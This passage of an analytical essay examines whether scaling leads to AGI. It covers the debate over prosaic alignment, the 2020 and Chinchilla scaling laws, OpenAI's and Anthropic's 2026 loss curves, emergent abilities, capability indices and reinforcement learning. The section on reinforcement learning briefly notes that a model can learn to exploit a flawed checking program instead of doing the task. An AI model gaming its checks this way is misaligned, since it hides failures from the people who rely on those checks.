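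Alignment work on current models might not carry over to far more capable systems, even if both are built with the same methods. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that training on human ratings works fairly well for current models but will predictably fail for superhuman ones, because people can't reliably supervise work they don't understand. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* expects developers to keep patching faults so that everything works in the cases they test, "until it doesn't". Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that alignment is difficult because some parts of the design must rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

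Optimists reply by citing experience. According to a reader's summary, Quintin Pope finds in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that improvements in capability have usually worked well with existing alignment methods. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) gives ordinary research a good chance of solving alignment for agents like current language models within ten years. This experience is relevant, but most of it comes from models whose work people could check. It provides little evidence about what happens when they can't, which is the situation that debate and amplification are meant for.

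The comments on Christiano's essay raise a narrower problem about dividing effort. He had claimed that, even if each possible design needed its own approach to alignment, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by at most:

1 / (probability of the most likely design)

If three designs have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a researcher who works on the most likely one has a 50% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would double the expected value of the effort. A commenter pointed out that a whole field would divide its effort among the designs. If it did so in proportion to their probabilities and the 20% design turned out to be right, only a fifth of the work would have been useful, and advance knowledge would have made the field five times as fast. Christiano replied that he meant the first unit of effort, which should go to the most likely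 design, and accepted that an unlucky researcher could lose far more.

Christiano's formula gives the average outcome, while the commenter's gives one particular outcome. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to each design's probability, 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of it is useful on average, compared with 50% if they work only on the most likely design. Dividing the effort can still be better if extra work on one design has diminishing returns. Christiano assumes this elsewhere, so his argument supports giving prosaic AGI the largest share of effort, as he recommends, but not all of it. The calculation also requires a list of possible designs, and nobody can assign researchers to an idea that hasn't been thought of yet.

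### Whether the models of late 2026 are prosaic AGI

Developers build the leading models with prosaic methods. Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation learning, which Christiano expected along with reinforcement learning. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, appeared in 2017, a year after Christiano's essay, but it is built around attention, which was already on his list.

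It is less clear whether these models have turned up any unknown unknowns. GPT-3, for example, was capable of few-shot learning although nobody had trained it for this directly. If that was a discovery about intelligence, language models arguably stopped being prosaic in 2020. But it can also be seen as an unexpected result of a familiar method. This reading fits Christiano's purpose better, because few-shot learning didn't replace the methods that safety researchers were preparing for.

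Whether the models are AGI depends more on definitions. *Position* (2026) quotes a 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and replies that very few researchers firmly say it has arrived. That was in May 2026, four months before GPT-6 Astra came out. If AGI means the ability to do most intellectual work, the case that the models qualify has grown stronger with each generation, and the remaining dispute is over how much work they can finish without help.

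*Creating Intelligence* (2026) argues for defining AGI by speed of learning, and points out that children have the same general intelligence as adults despite knowing much less. By this standard, a model that needs an enormous amount of training and then keeps its parameters fixed is not yet AGI, however much work it can do. The paper proposes a system that learns continuously through local rules, as brains are thought to do. The first AGI by this definition will be prosaic if continued training or a memory made from known parts is enough for such learning, but not if local rules turn out to be the only way to get it.

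## How training loss falls as compute grows

The argument for the strong scaling hypothesis starts from the measurable premise that loss keeps falling predictably as compute and data grow. Most of the public evidence comes from two studies, published in 2020 and 2022. Both found that loss falls along a smooth curve, but they differ on how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Both used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and until November 2026 outsiders had almost no data on whether loss was still falling at the frontier.

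### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured the loss on pages they had held back. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team also varied the number and width of the layers and the length of the passages.

A network's size affected its loss far more than its shape did. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network also affected loss. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones. A scaling law found for one method therefore may not hold for another.

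The study fitted one formula for each thing that might hold a model back:

- parameters, with plenty of data: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.076
- data, with a large enough model: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / tokens)^0.095
- compute, divided in the best way: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

These are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor k such that:

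k^−0.05 = 1/2, so k = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

The factor depends heavily on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs that all used the same batch size, and its exponent of 0.057 lowers the factor to about 190,000.

The compute law held over about eight orders of magnitude. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with loss on web pages. But the team had no theory to explain the curves, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

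"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicted where its own formulas would fail. Under its recipe, the amount of text grows much more slowly than compute. At around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, the compute formula therefore gives a lower loss than the data formula allows for so little text. The paper suggested that loss might level off at or before this point, at about 1.7, but warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days only months later, and GPT-4's estimated compute is about 24 times the predicted limit. Developers could exceed that limit by using more text than the recipe called for.

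### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Under the 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers trained increasingly large models on roughly the same amount of text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated it in three ways:

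1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. A very small model lacks capacity and a very large one sees too little text, so the loss forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to find the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs.

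If the best model size grows as a power of compute, the three methods give exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. The three lower exponents imply that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text.

The formula from the third method is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited number of training tokens.

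To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher. The formula gives:

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and for two larger runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
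|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Most of Gopher's penalty came from training on too little text, so a model a quarter of its size could do better. Chinchilla, a model of that size, had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of texts. Hoffmann and colleagues treated this result with caution because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might have included some of the test passages. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

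Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 can't be compared directly with the 1.73 that the GPT-3 formula gives for GPT-3, because the two formulas describe different texts, split into tokens differently. For a model of GPT-3's size and training, Hoffmann's formula gives 2.00, which is worse than Chinchilla's 1.94.

The balance point shows developers how to train with the least compute, but they can have good reasons to choose a different model size. A smaller model costs less to run, for example. Missing the best size also takes only a modest amount of extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

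### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower the learning rate gradually, and loss falls as they lower it. The 2020 study planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens and used loss measurements taken partway through to stand in for shorter runs. After 20 billion tokens, the learning rate in such a run is still high, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there.

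Short runs therefore looked worse than they had to. The distortion is greatest at small budgets, where it favours small models trained for longer, and it shrinks as the budget grows. This makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really does. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found little effect, but they had compared models trained almost to the point where loss stops falling, while their own recipe stops training well before that.

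Model size also mattered. Many models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most in the 2022 study had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line through the best runs bends slightly, so forecasts for large models based on small ones are misleading.

The two teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. In a network with 8 layers and a width of 512, the table has about 26 million parameters and the rest of the network about 25 million. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table is a negligible share of the parameters.

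Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recipes directly at a budget of 10^21 FLOP. The 2020 recipe put the best model size at 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs put it at 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 2020 formulas have a larger exponent for data than for parameters, so adding text seems more useful than adding parameters. The recipe still favoured parameters because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Later work has not overturned this finding, but it has changed the estimate of how far a developer should exploit it.

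### How far the formula can be trusted

The third method's estimates differed from those of the other two by more than its exponent suggests. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the first two methods put the best amount of training data at 1.5 trillion and 1.7 trillion tokens, and the third put it at 4.1 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, explained the gap by recovering the data from the published charts and fitting the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and rounding the constants had biased the predictions further. The original uncertainty range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

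Their corrected formula is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The corrected formula agrees with the first two methods that size and data should grow about equally. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original formula's 1.94. The gap is wider at ten times the parameters and tokens, where the corrected formula gives 1.89 and the original gives 1.81. That 1.81 is lower than the corrected formula's value for E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Fitted values of E are therefore a poor measure of how unpredictable human text is, and forecasts of how much further loss can fall are uncertain.

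Other researchers have tested how well the formula predicts runs larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicted them poorly, and that the errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer set of runs, with errors about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. An alternative formula did only slightly better when fitted to all the available runs. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of runs, the alternative's error far outside the range was about a sixth as large as the original formula's.

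Small errors matter because the expected gains are small. An error of 1% in Chinchilla's loss is about a sixth of the improvement that the original formula predicts from a hundred times the compute. The first premise is well supported if "predictably" means that loss falls smoothly and that a developer can forecast the next run from a series of smaller ones, but the support is much weaker if it means that a formula from 2022 can give the loss of a model trained with a thousand times the compute.

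### Whether the returns are too small

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the same curves show extremely poor returns to scaling, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. On this reading, AI improved quickly because developers increased their spending enormously, and the scaling laws give little reason to expect comparable gains from affordable increases.

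Charts can hide how quickly the compute needed for further gains grows. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord argues that many people misread OpenAI's charts for o1, an early model trained to reason at length. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply the compute by equal factors. A straight line therefore means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though it looks like steady progress. The essay is about compute used for answering, but charts of training loss usually have the same kind of axis.

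Kaplan and colleagues agree about the shape of the curve, writing in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns. Under their law, using 3,000 times the compute, roughly the estimated increase from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, lowers the loss by only a third. The dispute is over whether loss is the right thing to measure.

One reason to doubt this is that text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor that no model can get below. If that floor is anywhere near 1.7 or 1.8, no model could reach 0.97, which is half of Chinchilla's loss. The figure of a million comes from a formula with no floor, which treats all of the loss as reducible. In a thought experiment from Kaplan and colleagues, adding random tokens to every passage raises every model's loss by the same amount, so progress looks slower in percentage terms even though the models are no worse. The distance from the floor is a better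 measure, and by Hoffmann's formula a hundred times the compute halves it, from 0.25 to 0.12.

This reply answers the most dramatic version of Ord's argument, but the returns still diminish. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next lowers it by 0.06. A floor on the loss also doesn't make scaling more promising by itself, because it leaves less to gain.

The stronger reply is that small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. Kaplan and colleagues compare loss to the total size of an economy, which grows smoothly while the technologies behind the growth arrive one at a time. GPT-3, for example, became skilled at arithmetic with only a modest drop in loss. Ord's argument is therefore sound about the first premise, but a pessimistic conclusion about AGI also requires a claim about the second premise, that lower loss brings general ability.

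### The reported stall of 2024

In November 2024, news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were improving models less than expected. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model at the time, but smaller models trained to reason did much better on mathematics.

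"Stalled" could have meant several things. Loss might have stopped following the curve, which would count against the first premise. Loss might have fallen as expected while users noticed little difference, which would be a problem for the second. Or the companies might have failed to complete larger runs because of engineering faults or a lack of chips or text. The reports seldom distinguished between these possibilities, and no laboratory published the losses needed to do so.

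According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

The stall was therefore real in one sense, since most of OpenAI's new models predicted text no better than GPT-4. But GPT-4.5, the one much larger model, had a lower loss, as a scaling law would predict. That supports the first premise, though many people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that scaling had failed. The support is weak because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the loss fell as far as the company had forecast.

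### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the figures in November 2026. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and describe each model as it stood after pretraining. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column converts each one into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct next token.

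| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The values are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more repetitive than ordinary writing. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at values between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about one half.

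In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and let them meet at the date that fitted best, which was February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI included on its chart.

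Neither line should be read as a steady rate. At the first line's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would fall by less than 0.09 in four years, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The first line therefore averages an early drop with a long flat stretch. The second covers less than a year and only a few models. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year.

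*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum reply to METR, gives an explanation that requires no new kind of progress. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could train larger models in quick succession. gw estimates a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a very large run of three to four months.

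gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits both the long flat stretch and the date of the break. It also makes the rapid fall partly a matter of catching up, which OpenAI can't repeat once it has used the spare computing power and the backlog of ideas. Pachocki expects otherwise, and writes that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

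Loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but two combined measures of model ability, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR's researchers that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can gain a lot on ability tests by reasoning for longer, and none of that gain appears in its pretraining loss. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

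### Doubts about the measurement

Some of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary.

Suppose a piece of code is 1,000 tokens long and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, a larger vocabulary therefore tends to make new models look worse. The switch could have made the flat stretch after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it can't explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

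The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, and Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Because every model was tested on the same text, an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them, and random error alone is unlikely to produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

A greater concern is that the sample contains only one company's code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that can still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on history books or legal contracts. Results on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was general.

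In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which also falls. This makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to OpenAI's test. However, the two companies use different tokenizers, so their losses are not directly comparable.

### Loss against date and loss against compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against each model's date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. OpenAI may have changed the compute, training text, network and training method between any two models on the chart. A flat stretch could mean that more compute had stopped helping, or that OpenAI had not used much more of it for pretraining. A steep fall could come from larger runs or from better methods, which have very different implications for the scaling hypothesis.

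A rough calculation shows how little the chart can settle. If the 2020 exponent of 0.05 applied to this code, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take:

(0.91 / 0.76)^20 ≈ 37 times the compute

GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 45 times GPT-4's, so the size of the fall is compatible with the old law. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The exponent comes from small models trained on web pages, the estimate for Astra includes reinforcement learning, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI's methods did not improve in more than three years. If they did improve, the law would predict a larger fall than OpenAI measured, unless the loss on this code is already close enough to its floor to slow progress.

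Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help, but the methods would still differ from one model to the next. A proper test would keep the method and the training text fixed, train a series of models with increasing compute, and compare the largest model's loss with a forecast made from the others. Developers have reason to run such tests before committing to an expensive model, and Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Public results of this kind exist only for much smaller models.

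## From lower loss to greater ability

The second premise of the argument for scaling is that lower loss, together with further training of the model, leads to general ability as well as better text prediction.

In families of models that differ mainly in size, the larger models have lower loss and are also more capable. Meta's first LLaMA models, which range from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, score 96, 100, 107 and 110, in order of size, on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. It is much harder to tell at what loss a given ability will appear, or how much of a modern model's ability comes from its low loss.

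### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay close to chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise steeply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no progress.

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
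|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 family | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Beating chance on an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row favours the scaling hypothesis. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a network of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and beat chance.

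Some techniques also work only above a certain size. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Training on written instructions made models worse at 7 × 10^21 FLOP and better at 10^23. But another team soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design. These thresholds are therefore not fixed, and better text or a better method can produce an ability with less compute.

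### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains their argument, a test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates this with a curve of the form x^n, which stays near zero for most of its length and then rises steeply.

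Suppose that a model has to get every token of an answer right, that its errors are independent, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points to its accuracy on a single token. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of a correct 10-token answer is the accuracy on one token raised to the tenth power. At 89%, for example:

0.89^10 ≈ 0.31

| Relative compute | One token correct | 10-token answer correct | 30-token answer correct |
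|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 69% | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 31% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Accuracy on single tokens rises by the same amount at every step, but accuracy on 30-token answers stays almost zero for five models and then reaches 74%. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that most of the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer's team instead plotted smooth measures, such as the probability of the correct token.

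Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. When they measured loss on six of their emergent tasks, it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They nevertheless considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers that errors could spoil. But multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability, however steadily that probability has been rising.

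Other researchers think the argument goes too far. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still jumps suddenly when the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports sudden changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures. Schaeffer's team had accepted that some jumps might be genuine. Scoring probably explains many of the famous cases, but probably not all of them.

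*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a metric has to reflect mastery of the task. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still a wrong answer, so a model may learn gradually and still become useful all at once.

### Forecasting a particular ability

If the scoring method causes the jump, a forecaster can in principle predict it by extending the smooth curve and converting the result into a score on whole answers. This requires choosing the task in advance, having correct answers to measure against, and forecasting very precisely. In the example above, a forecast of 95% per token instead of 99% lowers the predicted score on 30-token answers from 74% to 21%. The loss measurements by Wei and colleagues showed hidden progress on all six tasks, but didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

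A model's average loss over all text is even less informative, because one average covers thousands of skills. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This is an improvement, since a small model trained on plenty of text can predict better than a large one trained on little. But researchers can't locate the threshold until someone has trained a model that passes it. Pachocki's expectation of transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70 is therefore better read as an informed guess than as a consequence of a scaling law.

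### How a capability index works

Comparing loss with ability across several years requires one measure of ability. Single tests do this badly, because strong models all score close to 100% on the old ones and weak models all score close to zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests with the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

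Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 95% and a model one unit below it scores 5%.

A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so it doesn't build a trend over time into the results.

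The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. One way to interpret the differences is through the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates tracked it well. By their formula, a 10-point increase on the public scale corresponds to tasks nearly five times as long.

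A single number also leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves images. The index can reflect only the tests that exist, so it contains little about running a business or maintaining a friendship.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores for the same models.

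| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in ability. Across the three Claude models, ability rose 10 points in eight months with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's scores agree with Anthropic's to within about two points, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the popular name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

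GPT-4.5, by contrast, predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal's report, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. An ordinary amount of later training will bring a model with a given loss to a certain level of ability, and more RL can take it much further.

The comparison doesn't show that loss is irrelevant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models that answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. But GPT-4.5 also came out nine months later, when OpenAI knew more about the later stages of training. GPT-4.1 came out two months after GPT-4.5 and was much cheaper to use, and Epoch AI gives the two models practically the same score. If GPT-4.1's loss was close to GPT-4's, as was true of most OpenAI models from those years, then improvements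 in the later stages of training could explain the whole 10-point difference.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) points out that the gap between GPT-4o and o1 arose after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

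RL works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. A common version of it goes as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
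3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem. It makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If checking a result or starting again tends to produce correct answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to show it a good chain of reasoning. Pretraining doesn't favor success in this way, because it teaches the model to predict whatever people wrote, including their mistakes.

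This method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance. Better pretraining can therefore make RL more effective even when it adds little to the score by itself. This is probably the best defence of the second premise against Kaplan's figures.

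Developers also need a large supply of tasks and reliable ways to check the results. Anthropic has several thousand RL environments (practice tasks together with their checking programs), according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If a checking program has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, and more compute makes this problem worse.

### What longer reasoning adds

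A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before producing the next token. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a comparable number of layers. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, then reading them back and continuing from there.

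On some tasks, such as addition, a small change in how a model answers can replace a very large amount of pretraining. GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right when it had to answer without writing out the steps. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit sums in a model of 40 million parameters, trained with about 3,500 times less compute than GPT-3. That model was far less general than GPT-3, however, because the researchers had trained it specifically to write out such steps.

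Long reasoning also brings back compounding errors. If each step is 99% reliable, an argument of 100 steps is correct only 37% of the time. A model benefits from thinking for longer only if it can notice and fix its mistakes, which RL rewards. This is why developers usually introduce long reasoning and RL together, and why it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Unlike a better pretrained model, long reasoning costs extra every time somebody uses it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before a 100-token answer uses roughly a hundred times the compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI's scores show what they gain:

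| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, though all five are in the same direction. They are small compared with the 18-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o on the same index. The standard versions already reason at length, so the table shows only the gain from further inference.

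### Whether RL levels off

Pretraining has had published scaling laws since 2020, while RL had none of comparable detail until late 2025. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how often a model solves held-out problems as RL compute increases. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than the power laws used for pretraining:

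pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

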